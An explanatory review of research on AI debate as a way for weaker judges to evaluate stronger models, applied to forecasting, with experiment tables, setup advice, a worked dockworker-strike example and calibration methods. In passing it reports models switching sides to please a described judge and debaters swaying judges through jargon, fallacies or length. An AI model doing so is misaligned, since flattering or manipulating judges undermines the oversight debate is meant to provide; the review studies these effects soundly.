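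Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal then changed the format in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). One model proposes an answer, and a second copy of the same model acts as a critic and decides whether to agree. The judge sees the problem, the answer and the critic's reasoning, and decides whether the answer is correct. The researchers call this debate, but it is closer to peer review because neither copy has to defend a position it disagrees with. A commenter on their follow-up post objected that it is really a grader with extra help, and the researchers agreed that it isn't adversarial. This format therefore tests whether criticism from a stronger model helps a weaker judge, but not whether assigned advocates do.

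The follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026), added mathematics and compared four versions of what the judge sees. The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. If 61% of the answers are right, a judge who approves all of them has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Answer and its defence (consultancy) | Answer and one critique | Full exchange with rebuttals |
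|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
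| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The commenter also worried that macro-F1 favours debate, since it rewards a judge for approving and rejecting in more even proportions. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting plain accuracy. By that measure, the full exchange beat consultancy by a statistically significant 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points on five of the eight rows. The differences on the other three rows were 1.5 points or less and could be due to chance.

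Debate looks less favourable when compared with the "answer only" column. On maths, the gpt-oss judge was 5 points more accurate after the full exchange than after consultancy, but its macro-F1 was no higher than when it saw the bare answer. Consultancy had made the judge worse, and the critic only reversed that effect. Compared with the bare answer, the full exchange raised macro-F1 by between 0.05 and 0.19 on four rows, barely changed it on three, and lowered it by 0.05 on the last. On code, adding a second consultant didn't match debate, so extra computing alone doesn't explain the gain there.

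Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a gain, based on the five code and logic pairs. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must test the critic's claims. In the two code pairs that didn't gain, the critic was no better than the judge. In the three pairs that did, judges who saw the critique scored within about 3 points of the critic's macro-F1.

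The measure of testing was how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairs, the rate was at least 78% in every format. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem in 82% of cases after consultancy but only 31% after the exchange with a critic, and the small Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. These judges tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it against the problem.

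The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairs, so the data can't show which one matters. The June post also casts doubt on how much the testing achieved. The larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Recall for the gpt-oss judge, which tested far less often, fell from 0.903 to 0.564, a slightly smaller drop. Critics tend to be wrong on the harder problems, which must explain part of both drops, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly rubber-stamping the critic.

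### Rebuttals added almost nothing

Elasky and colleagues found that in the successful code and logic pairs, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. The 2024 experiments also suggest that extra rounds help little. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, model judges did best after one or two rounds, and weaker judges got worse with more rounds. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect when they cut debates from three turns to one.

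The experiment with human debaters is a partial exception. Judges ended a quarter of the debates they got wrong after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. That is only about six debates, and nobody knows whether another round would have changed the verdicts.

In the 2026 tests, a further exchange after the critic's opening statement added nothing. That statement was already a reply, because the critic had read the proposed answer. The result is a reason to doubt that a third or fourth round is worth running in a forecasting debate. It doesn't justify dropping replies when advocates write their openings at the same time, because those openings don't respond to each other.

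### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), the latest of these experiments, returns to assigned sides and compares human and model judges on the same material. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. One pair was about whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or dealt only with exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The debaters had no documents that the judge lacked. Each judge chose a statement before and after the debate.

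The researchers recruited the human judges online, and each judge read one debate. They arranged for about half to begin with a mistaken view of the general subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92), with p = 0.028. In the consultancy group, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within the range expected by chance.

The contrast is less decisive than it looks, because the debate group happened to start lower and so had more room to rise. The two groups finished 9 points apart, a gap that chance could easily produce with about 90 people in one and 80 in the other. People guessing at random would get 53 or more out of 92 right about 9% of the time. But other groups in the study also improved. One went from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading debates, though this was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Together these results suggest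 that debate helps people on such questions, but how much is uncertain.

Model judges started from a much higher level, and their results were mixed.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
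| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

GPT-5.2 was the only model to improve significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's decline just missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05, so it may be due to chance. However, consultancy lowered the same judge's accuracy by a similar amount, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041). The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from well above chance before the debate to about chance after it. Two other small models also declined, though not significantly.

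The researchers' explanation is that the large models had probably seen these facts in training. A judge that is already right 92% of the time has little accuracy to gain from a debate and can still lose some. To leave more room for improvement, they told judges to adopt a general view of the subject that was right in half the runs and wrong in the other half, which lowered initial accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, both significant increases. Accuracy barely changed for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The judges were also told to give up the assigned view if the debate offered strong enough reasons, so these results may partly reflect how each model handled the conflicting instructions.

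The pattern again weakly fits the idea that the judge should be moderately weaker than the debaters, since Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to Opus 4.5 and the small models too far below it. The human judges don't fit this idea, because they gained from debate even though they were presumably furthest from the debaters in knowledge of these subjects. But people and models differ in too many other ways for the experiment to settle the question.

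### Which conditions a forecasting system can meet

Across these experiments, debate helped most when the debaters had evidence that the judge lacked. It also helped some judges even when no evidence was hidden, if the debaters were better at the task than the judge and the judge tested their claims. A forecasting system can partly reproduce each of these conditions, but they help less in forecasting than they did in the experiments.

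Giving only the advocates a file that the judge could have read would make debate look more useful but make the forecast worse, because in the reading tests, judges who had the whole text beat judges who had only the debate. Giving the advocates extra documents makes sense when there is far more to search than the judge can take in, such as several years of the safety regulator's minutes in the metro example. Even then, the gain will probably be smaller than in the reading tests, because the minutes don't contain the answer. Verified quotations should carry over well to forecasting, since a program can confirm that a sentence appears in the minutes, though not that it is true.

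Making the advocates better than the judge only requires giving them a stronger model. This makes sense in AI oversight, where the people in charge can't trust the strong model's answer. But a forecaster can score the strong model on past questions and, if it does better than the judge, use its probability directly. In the critic experiments, the successful judges ended up about as good as the critic. If forecasting works the same way, a weak judge would at best arrive at a forecast that the strong model could have given in one call.

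A forecaster would normally want the best available model as the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate made the judge less accurate in a similar case, where Gemini 1.5 Pro judged debates between copies of itself and no information was hidden from the judge.

Of these conditions, a designer has the most control over whether the judge tests claims. The designer can read a sample of transcripts, reject judge models that only summarise, and give the chosen one a search tool. In the metro debate, such a judge could confirm that the regulator has issued no certificate, look up how late the last three lines opened, and find out whether one contractor caused two of the delays. These checks would settle the facts, but the judge would still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

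## Setting up the advocates and their evidence

The judge can only weigh what reaches it, so a debate depends heavily on choices the designer makes before the judge reads anything. Forecasting debates have no standard procedure, but earlier experiments and existing forecasting systems suggest this order:

1. Fix the resolution criteria and the forecast date.
2. Gather the evidence.
3. Record independent forecasts.
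4. Assign the sides.
5. Exchange arguments.
6. Pass the record to the judge.

Most of the evidence for particular setup choices comes from questions with known answers or moral questions with no agreed answer, so it is only a rough guide for forecasting.

### Fixing the question

Resolution criteria state what counts as YES, which source will settle the question and by when. In the metro example, "open to passengers" might or might not include a preview weekend for invited guests. A single forecaster who notices the ambiguity can allow for both readings, but advocates have a reason to exploit it, since the loose reading helps YES and the strict one helps NO. The judge may then end up with an argument about wording. To prevent this, the designer can ask a model to list the ambiguous cases and rule on each one before the debate starts.

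Every document in the file must be from the forecast date or earlier, so that no later information leaks in when the designer tests the method on questions that have already resolved.

### Gathering the evidence

The simplest arrangement is to give both advocates the same set of documents. The designer only has to run one search, and each advocate can check everything the other cites. But neither can bring up a document that the search missed.

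If the advocates search separately, they will probably find more evidence between them. The YES advocate will look for test runs and announcements, and the NO advocate for missing permits and past delays. But each will then have documents the other hasn't seen, so a misleading selection from them may go unanswered.

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber et al., 2026) studied single forecasters using both separate searches and shared evidence. For 15 Metaculus questions, each of about 30 forecasting runs did its own web searches. For 59 college basketball games, every run used the same small set of scouting reports, so differences between runs could not come from web searches. Giving the advocates in a debate a shared file has the same advantage, because the designer knows that any disagreement comes from how they interpret the evidence, not from different search results.

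A compromise is to let the advocates search separately, then pool the results before either one writes. Each advocate still searches for evidence that favors its own side, but both advocates and the judge can read all the results. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) studies the effect of leaving evidence divided, though in deliberation rather than debate.

The designer must also decide how closely to tie arguments to sources. In the reading experiments, judges did best when debaters could only quote the text. A forecasting debate needs more than quotations, because no document contains the step from "no certificate yet" to "probably late". A workable rule is that debaters must quote a dated source for every factual claim and name the facts behind every inference. A program can then check the quotations and their dates.

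### Recording forecasts before anyone argues

Several models, or several copies of one model, should forecast the question from the file before they see any arguments. In the deliberation experiments in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), three models each received the question, its resolution criteria and a package of information, and gave a forecast before any exchange.

These forecasts take less compute than a debate and are the baseline it has to beat. The designer has to collect them before the models read the arguments. Telling models to stay independent is a poor substitute. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026), agents revise their views during a discussion, and the system told them to reason independently whenever their disagreement became too small. With three agents, it gave this instruction in 97% of debates, with no measurable effect.

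The judge should also record a forecast before the debate, because otherwise the designer can't tell whether the debate changed it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku judged repeated debates on 145 moral and opinion questions. It picked the same answer to a question about 85% of the time, even though the debaters changed, and the researchers suspect that its prior views played a large part.

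The independent forecasts can also show what the debate should be about. Reber and colleagues define a crux as a sub-question on which a model's forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. Asking the model to predict the cruxes worked badly. The researchers pooled the predicted cruxes with those they found by comparing the forecasts, then grouped the ones that meant the same thing. Fewer groups contained both kinds than when the "predicted" and "found" labels were shuffled at random.

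For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive. One actual disagreement between the forecasts was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game, which an advocate could settle with one quotation. The mismatch may be partly because predicted cruxes are broader than real ones, but a designer needs the narrow ones.

A designer should therefore compare the recorded forecasts and give the advocates the points on which they differ. A few forecasts won't reveal every crux. In the basketball games, five forecasts revealed 61% of the distinct cruxes that Reber and colleagues found with nine.

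### Assigning the sides

If models can choose their sides, two good forecasters will often choose the same one. On a question with a 5% chance of YES, both would probably argue NO.

Models may also choose a side to please the judge. Carro and colleagues asked models which position they wanted to defend and described a judge whose values conflicted with the models' own. The models often switched to the position this judge would favour, but rarely did so without a description of the judge. Assigning the sides and hiding the judge's first forecast from the advocates is safer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* did both.

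The next choice is whether to use one model for both sides or two different models. Two models may overlook different things, but one may be more persuasive than the other. In the experiments on moral and opinion questions, OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates against three other models. If a model like that always argues YES, the judge's forecasts will tend to be too high. The designer can fix this by running the debate a second time with the models on opposite sides and averaging the two forecasts, though this doubles the compute.

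Using one model for both sides removes the difference in skill but not every imbalance. Carro and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed. The judge may therefore lean toward the model's own opinion because that side is argued more persuasively. If the designer later averages the judge's forecast with independent forecasts from the same model, that opinion counts twice.

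However, when another model compared individual arguments, it rated those that debaters made against their own beliefs as clearer and more relevant, and it tended to find more evidence in them.

### Arguing for an unlikely outcome

Assigning sides to advocates causes the most trouble when one answer is very unlikely. An advocate told to argue that an event with a 2% chance will happen has to exaggerate, and the judge must then either believe the exaggeration or discount everything the advocate writes.

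The advocate has a more modest job that it can do honestly. Moving a judge from 2% to 6% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 3. Such a move would be a large improvement if 6% is right, and the advocate never has to claim that the event is likely. The instructions for both sides should ask for:

- the strongest evidence for the assigned answer, with its source and date
- the base rate the advocate accepts, meaning how often such events have happened in comparable cases, and why those cases are comparable
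- a specific observation that would raise or lower its estimate

The base rate stops an advocate from presenting a vivid detail as if it were the judge's only evidence. It also gives the opponent something specific to dispute, since most arguments about base rates are about which past cases to count.

The judge should be more cautious with an advocate's answer about what would change the estimate, because models are poor at naming cruxes. Reber and colleagues cite CruxBench, which scores a named crux by how far its resolution moves a prediction market. The best model scored 0.016 bits, while picking a moment at random scored 0.007. An advocate's answer can suggest what to check, but it isn't a reliable account of what the forecast depends on.

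An advocate should be free to concede a fact but not to change sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* required each debater to hold one general position throughout. The researchers feared that models trained to be truthful would otherwise settle on the same view and express it in different words.

### Exchanging arguments and passing on the record

In a sequential debate, the second advocate reads the first's argument before writing its own. This allows an immediate, direct reply but gives one side the last word. In the experiments on moral and opinion questions, the judge favoured the second debater by a wide margin in every pairing of models but one. A forecasting debate that always let NO speak second would probably produce forecasts that are too low.

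In a simultaneous debate, each advocate writes an opening without seeing the other's. They then read each other's openings and write their replies at the same time. The judge still has to read one side first, so *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* prepared every debate in both orders.

A debate with only opening statements takes less compute, but one round of replies lets each advocate correct a misleading claim. Further rounds changed few verdicts in the experiments on questions with known answers. Equal word limits also help, because a judge may otherwise mistake a longer argument for a stronger one.

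The judge's record should contain the resolution criteria, the evidence file, the full arguments and the results of the quotation checks. It should omit the models' names, which might sway the judge. Replacing the arguments with a summary is risky, because whoever writes it has to decide which points matter, and that is part of the judge's job.

### The bull and bear researchers of TradingAgents

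*TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a system modelled on a trading firm. Four analyst models report on a company's accounts, the news, public sentiment and price patterns. A "bull" researcher argues for investing in the company and a "bear" researcher for caution. Both read the same reports and debate for as many rounds as a facilitator sets. The facilitator then picks the prevailing view, so this stage produces a winner rather than a probability. A trader makes a plan, and a risk team and a fund manager review it.

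In a sample exchange about Apple in November 2024, two advocates drew opposite conclusions from the same facts. Apple's share price was about 38 times its earnings per share. The bull argued that this reflected investors' confidence in future growth, while the bear argued that it left little room for error. They also disagreed about the significance of share sales by executives. Neither gave a base rate, such as how often similarly expensive shares had fallen over the following months. The bull wrote first and had to guess what the bear would say, while the bear could respond to the bull's points.

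Xiao and colleagues' system returned 26.6% on Apple, 24.4% on Google and 23.2% on Amazon in a simulation covering January to March 2024. They compared it with buying and holding the shares and with four rule-based trading strategies. They didn't test a single model with the same data, or a version of the system without the two debating researchers. The gains could have come from the data, the risk team or luck, so the experiment doesn't support their conclusion that debate "significantly enhances trading performance".

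There are other reasons for doubt. The test lasted only three months because each prediction took 11 model calls and more than 20 tool calls. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmarking study that criticised some financial experiments for choosing short periods of rising prices. Holding the shares over these months would have earned 17.1% on Amazon and 7.8% on Google but lost 5.2% on Apple. The annual figures also look wrong. By the paper's formula, a gain of 26.6% in three months is more than 150% a year, but the paper reports 30.5%.

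web3spreads' *Bull/Bear Debate Agent*, the documentation for some trading software, overstates the TradingAgents result by citing it as evidence that multi-agent systems beat single agents, which the paper did not test. The software makes three model calls per decision. It requires exactly three arguments from each side, with specific data points, and gives a summary of them to the model that decides. The sample summary ends by calling the overall picture "cautiously bullish", so the deciding model receives a verdict along with the arguments.

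### The courtroom forecaster

Another design stages each forecast as a trial, which is closer to a forecasting debate. Its prompts are public in a dataset of questions from Manifold, a prediction market where users write the questions. One model searches the web, keeps six articles and summarises them. A prosecutor then argues from the summary for a high probability, and a defence argues for a low one. Eleven jurors with invented ages, professions and home regions read the summary and both arguments, and each gives a probability. A model called the judge reports the median, so the jurors do most of what a judge does in an ordinary debate.

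The design has some good features. The advocates argue for a higher or lower probability and don't have to claim certainty. Neither sees the other's opening, so neither has the advantage of replying, although the jurors always read the prosecution first.

The evidence is a weaker part of the design. The advocates see only the summary and can't search, so they can't quote the articles or notice what the summary left out. They also never reply to each other, and nobody records a forecast before the arguments. The judge writes rules for the trial, but the later prompts don't include them.

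Some of the questions also lack resolution criteria. One consists only of "NFL Jaguars vs Titans", so the prosecutor has to argue for a high probability without knowing which team's win counts as YES. Another asks whether a tsunami will cause more than 10 "casualties" in San Francisco, which could mean deaths alone or deaths and injuries. The dataset contains no forecasts or scores, so it provides no evidence of the method's accuracy.

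### A sample debate

Suppose it is 1 September, and the question is whether dockworkers at a port will strike before 1 October. Their contract expires on 15 September. The criteria define a strike as a work stoppage of at least 24 hours that the union has called and the port authority has confirmed. An overtime ban doesn't count.

One model call writes the search queries, and another compiles a file of dated passages. Three copies of the judge model then forecast independently, giving 6%, 10% and 18%. A further call compares their reasons. The lowest forecast relies on the fact that the union has not filed the legally required strike notice. The highest relies on a recent vote in which 91% of members supported a strike. The designer asks the advocates to address both points but doesn't show them the forecasts.

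Two more copies of the model write the openings simultaneously.

| | YES advocate | NO advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest evidence | On 20 August, 91% of members voted for a strike, the highest share on record. | The union has filed no strike notice. Before both earlier strikes, it had filed one by this stage. |
| Base rate | Strikes followed 2 of the 9 past contract expiries that had a strike vote, or 22%. | Strikes followed 2 of all 24 past contract expiries, or 8%. |
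| What would change the estimate | An extension of the contract would lower it. | A strike notice would raise it. |

In its reply, the YES advocate addresses the missing notice: "The law required 28 days' notice before both earlier strikes, so the union had to file early. Since 2024 it has required only 14. The union can file as late as 16 September and still strike this month." The advocate also quotes the old and new versions of the law from the file.

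In its reply, the NO advocate answers the point about the vote: "I accept 22% as the starting point. But on 28 August the employers raised their pay offer from 3% to 5%, and the union wants 6%. Before both earlier strikes, the two sides were still more than four points apart at this stage." It quotes the employers' announcement and two old news reports.

After the replies, the missing notice, which was the main reason for the lowest forecast, looks like weak evidence. Both sides accept the higher base rate, although it comes from only two strikes. The judge now has to decide how much the smaller pay gap matters. The replies were simultaneous, so the YES advocate has had no chance to answer that point, and the judge will have to check it in the file.

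The table compares the number of model calls in this example and in the courtroom forecaster. The total for the sample debate includes two judge calls, one for each order of the arguments.

| Step | Sample debate | Courtroom forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Jury profiles and trial rules | 0 | 2 |
| Search query and evidence file or summary | 2 | 2 |
| Independent forecasts | 3 | 0 |
| Comparison of the forecasts | 1 | 0 |
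| Openings | 2 | 2 |
| Replies | 2 | 0 |
| Judging | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 12 | 18 |

The courtroom total could be higher if a model also selects the articles. If the sample debate used two different models as advocates, swapping their sides would add four advocate calls and two judge calls, bringing its total to 18 as well.

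## Turning the debate into a probability

Once the advocates have finished, the judge has to turn their arguments into a number. A judge who only decides which side won will often get the number wrong, so the instructions should set out these steps:

1. Before reading the arguments, record a forecast and the main reasons for it.
2. List the claims that both sides accept.
3. Check the disputed claims against the evidence file.
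4. Give each piece of evidence a rough likelihood ratio.
5. State a probability, without naming a winner.

In the port example, suppose the judge recorded a 10% chance of a strike before the debate, partly because the union had filed no strike notice. Both advocates then agreed that strikes had followed 2 of the 9 past contract expiries with a strike vote, so the judge starts from odds of 2 to 7, or 22%. If it started from its own 10% and then adjusted for the missing notice, it would count that evidence twice.

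The judge confirms from the file that the notice period is now 14 days and that the employers have raised their offer to 5%. It then weighs what the base rate doesn't account for.

| Evidence | Why it matters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 91% voted to strike, the highest share on record | The base rate already covers having a vote, so only the size of this one is new | 1.25 |
| No strike notice by 1 September | The union can still file until 16 September | 0.8 |
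| The two sides are one point apart on pay | They were more than four points apart before both earlier strikes | 0.5 |

The three ratios multiply to 0.5, so the odds fall from 2/7 to 1/7 and the judge forecasts 12.5%. The ratios are guesses, but the judge can give reasons for them. It might estimate that 76% of unions about to strike would not have filed yet, compared with 95% of those that won't strike, which gives a ratio of 0.76/0.95 = 0.8. Under the old 28-day rule, the union would have had to file by 2 September to strike that month. That ratio might then have been 0.1 instead of 0.8, and the forecast about 2%. The YES advocate's reply about the law therefore raised the forecast by about ten percentage points.

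Multiplying the ratios requires the pieces of evidence to be independent of each other given the outcome, as *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) states for a forecasting system that multiplies them. They may not be independent here, since the large vote could be the reason the employers raised their offer. *LEAP* (2026) gives each log likelihood ratio a weight and multiplies the weighted sum by a further factor. A factor of 0.5 would halve the effect of all the evidence and put the port forecast at 17%.

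The product of Bayesian updating shouldn't automatically become the forecast. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) presents a single forecaster that searches the web and states a new probability after each step. Explicit Bayesian updating, using likelihoods estimated by a language model, made its forecasts less accurate. Keeping a running written record of the probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions helped two of the three models tested, raising the Brier Index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. It did not improve GPT-5.4's score.

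The ratios are still useful for finding mistakes. *BASIL* (2025) tests whether models change their estimates to please users. It asks a model for its prior, the likelihood of the evidence under each outcome and its final probability, then compares that final probability with the one Bayes' rule gives. A judge that lists the ratios above and then gives a probability of 40% must have relied on something it didn't list.

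### A better case for YES doesn't make YES likely

The YES advocate arguably won the port debate. It answered the strongest objection and got its opponent to accept a higher base rate. A strike is still unlikely, because most of these disputes end without one.

Models and people can rate arguments without considering whether the conclusion is true. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, had language models rate 631 speeches on topics such as banning anonymous posts. People had already rated how good each one was as an opening speech. Larger models ranked the speeches much as people did, and strong models scored speeches by GPT-4.1 above those by expert human debaters. If a model can write an excellent speech for either side, the quality of the speech is weak evidence about the outcome.

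A win can still count as evidence, weighted by its likelihood ratio. Suppose YES advocates win 60% of debates on questions that resolve YES and 50% of debates on questions that resolve NO. A YES win then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which raises a 10% forecast to about 12%. A judge who takes a YES win to mean that YES is more likely than not will instead forecast above 50%.

### How far to trust the judge's number

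*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which debate made people's confidence more accurate. The claims were about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. One copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another that it was false, over three rounds, and the judge could question them. Judges gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 before and after each session. The control condition was consultancy, and each condition had 448 sessions.

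| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

The judges' initial scores were worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. Debate improved their scores to below 0.25, while consultancy raised them much further above it. Consultancy did the most harm to judges with mainstream views on COVID-19, who abandoned a correct answer in 23% of consultancy sessions, compared with 9% of debates.

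Even after debate, the judges' confidence ratings were poor. The judges were right 70% of the time, so they would have scored 0.21 by saying "70% sure" about every answer. They scored worse than that because they were overconfident, especially above 80%. The scale may be part of the problem, since a confidence below 50 in one's own answer to a true/false question makes no sense as a probability.

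The comparison also favours debate somewhat. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancy sessions first, with 68 judges, then picked 51 of them for the debates, partly for thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. Judges in the two conditions began with similar Brier scores, so the 51 probably knew no more about the claims, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

Model judges can be overconfident too. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to judge debates about stories it could not read. The stock model gave overconfident probabilities and agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

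Arnesen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the judge on 1,611 transcripts of debates and consultancies, using the verdicts and confidence levels of human judges as labels. About 10% of those verdicts were wrong, but the fine-tuned judge was still more accurate and better calibrated than the judge without fine-tuning. They got better calibration from the probability the model assigned to each debater's name as its next word than from the probabilities it wrote out.

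*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found the opposite for a judge comparing 490 pairs of answers. Written probabilities missed the observed frequencies by 12 percentage points on average, and internal ones by 27. Even the written probabilities were unreliable, as answers the judge gave a 60% to 80% chance of being better were better only 46% of the time. Fine-tuning may explain the conflicting results, but a designer would have to test both methods on their own judge.

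Calibration also varies between models on the same task. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026), models estimated the probability that attempts at coding problems would pass. Attempts that the Claude and Gemini judges gave more than an 85% chance passed 40% to 50% of the time, while the DeepSeek judge's probabilities were close to the observed pass rates.

### Order, length and style

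A judge may favour whichever side it reads first or last. In the moral and opinion debates described earlier, the second speaker usually had the advantage. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge depended on whether the correct debater spoke first, while a smaller Qwen judge was less sensitive to order. The bias differs between judges, so no single speaking order is fair to both sides.

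Style can sway people even when the facts stay the same. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about who committed the crime in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's arguments to include jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim meant to anchor the reader. Among 369 human judges, the changes moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The effect was about the same size for all four techniques, though none was statistically significant on its own.

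This probably overstates the effect of ordinary bad style, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one model judge. But an advocate rewarded for winning would also keep whatever sways judges. The longer arguments also added a reason, so they differed in more than length.

Length can also make arguments harder to judge. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), models that ranked the arguments in a debate did best on short ones, and their performance varied with an argument's position. Worked examples and step-by-step instructions reduced both problems. Another easy precaution is to have the judge write down its criteria before it sees the arguments. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges compared answers more consistently when they did this.

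Giving the judge a critic can make its verdicts less consistent. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked a model to choose the better of two answers, had a second model criticise the choice, and then let the first model revise its verdict. They call this debate, but neither model has an assigned answer to defend. They measured how often the verdict stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. For DeepSeek-V3, this fell from 82% to 72% after one round of criticism and did not recover over two more. Consistency also fell when they made one answer longer or said that most people preferred it.

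A lower rate could mean that the criticism made the verdicts more random, but the critic's bias also seems to matter. After three rounds with a copy of itself as critic, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time. With a critic that Ma and colleagues had modified to ignore order, it did so 83% of the time.

### Averaging the orders and correcting overconfidence

The simplest remedy for order bias is to have the judge read the debate in both orders. If the advocates wrote simultaneously, the designer only has to swap the texts, as Carro and colleagues did. For a sequential debate, the designer has to rerun it with the other side opening.

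Suppose the judge on another question gives a probability of 70% when it reads YES first and 52% when it reads NO first. The log-odds are 0.847 and 0.080. Their average is 0.464, which corresponds to a probability of 61%.

An ordinary average of the two probabilities also gives 61%, but the methods differ near the extremes. For forecasts of 2% and 20%, the ordinary average is 11% and the log-odds average is 7%. Murphy found a small advantage for log-odds when combining several runs of one forecaster. Since 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, the designer has to set a minimum and maximum forecast first. Murphy's agent can't submit anything below 2% or above 98%, which would rule out a correct forecast of 0.5%. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) uses looser limits of 0.1% and 99.9%.

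Averaging doesn't help if the judge is overconfident in both orders. For that, the designer can use past questions to fit a correction known as Platt scaling:

adjusted log-odds = a × (judge's log-odds) + b

The slope a is below 1 for an overconfident judge, and the intercept b corrects a general lean toward YES or NO. With a slope of 0.7 and no intercept, log-odds of 0.464 become 0.325, and the forecast falls from 61% to 58%. The same slope turns 80% into 73% and 95% into 89%.

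A judge that hedges needs a slope above 1. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 forecast whether a swimming record would stand for about another month. The model's reasoning implied a chance of more than 99% that the record would stand in any given week, and about 99.5% over four weeks, but it answered 97%.

To fit the correction, the designer converts the judge's forecasts on resolved questions to log-odds and runs a logistic regression that predicts the outcomes, coded as 1 or 0, from them. The regression finds the slope and intercept that minimize average log loss. The past forecasts must come from the same procedure as the new ones. For example, a slope fitted on single readings would be too low for the average of two, because averaging already removes some of the overconfidence. The designer should also test the correction on questions not used to fit it.

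Fitted corrections can help a good deal. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), Platt scaling lowered Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129. Its score for ranking likely events above unlikely ones stayed at 0.723, because Platt scaling with a positive slope preserves the forecasts' order. The correction can make a judge's confidence more appropriate, but it can't make up for anything the judge missed in the debate.

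### When the slope misleads

The most common problem is probably too little data. If about two thirds of a judge's past forecasts lie between 18% and 82%, the standard error of the slope with 100 resolved questions is about 0.18. A fitted slope of 0.7 would then have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.35 to 1.05, which includes 1, so the judge might need no correction. The uncertainty is larger if many of the questions concern the same event.

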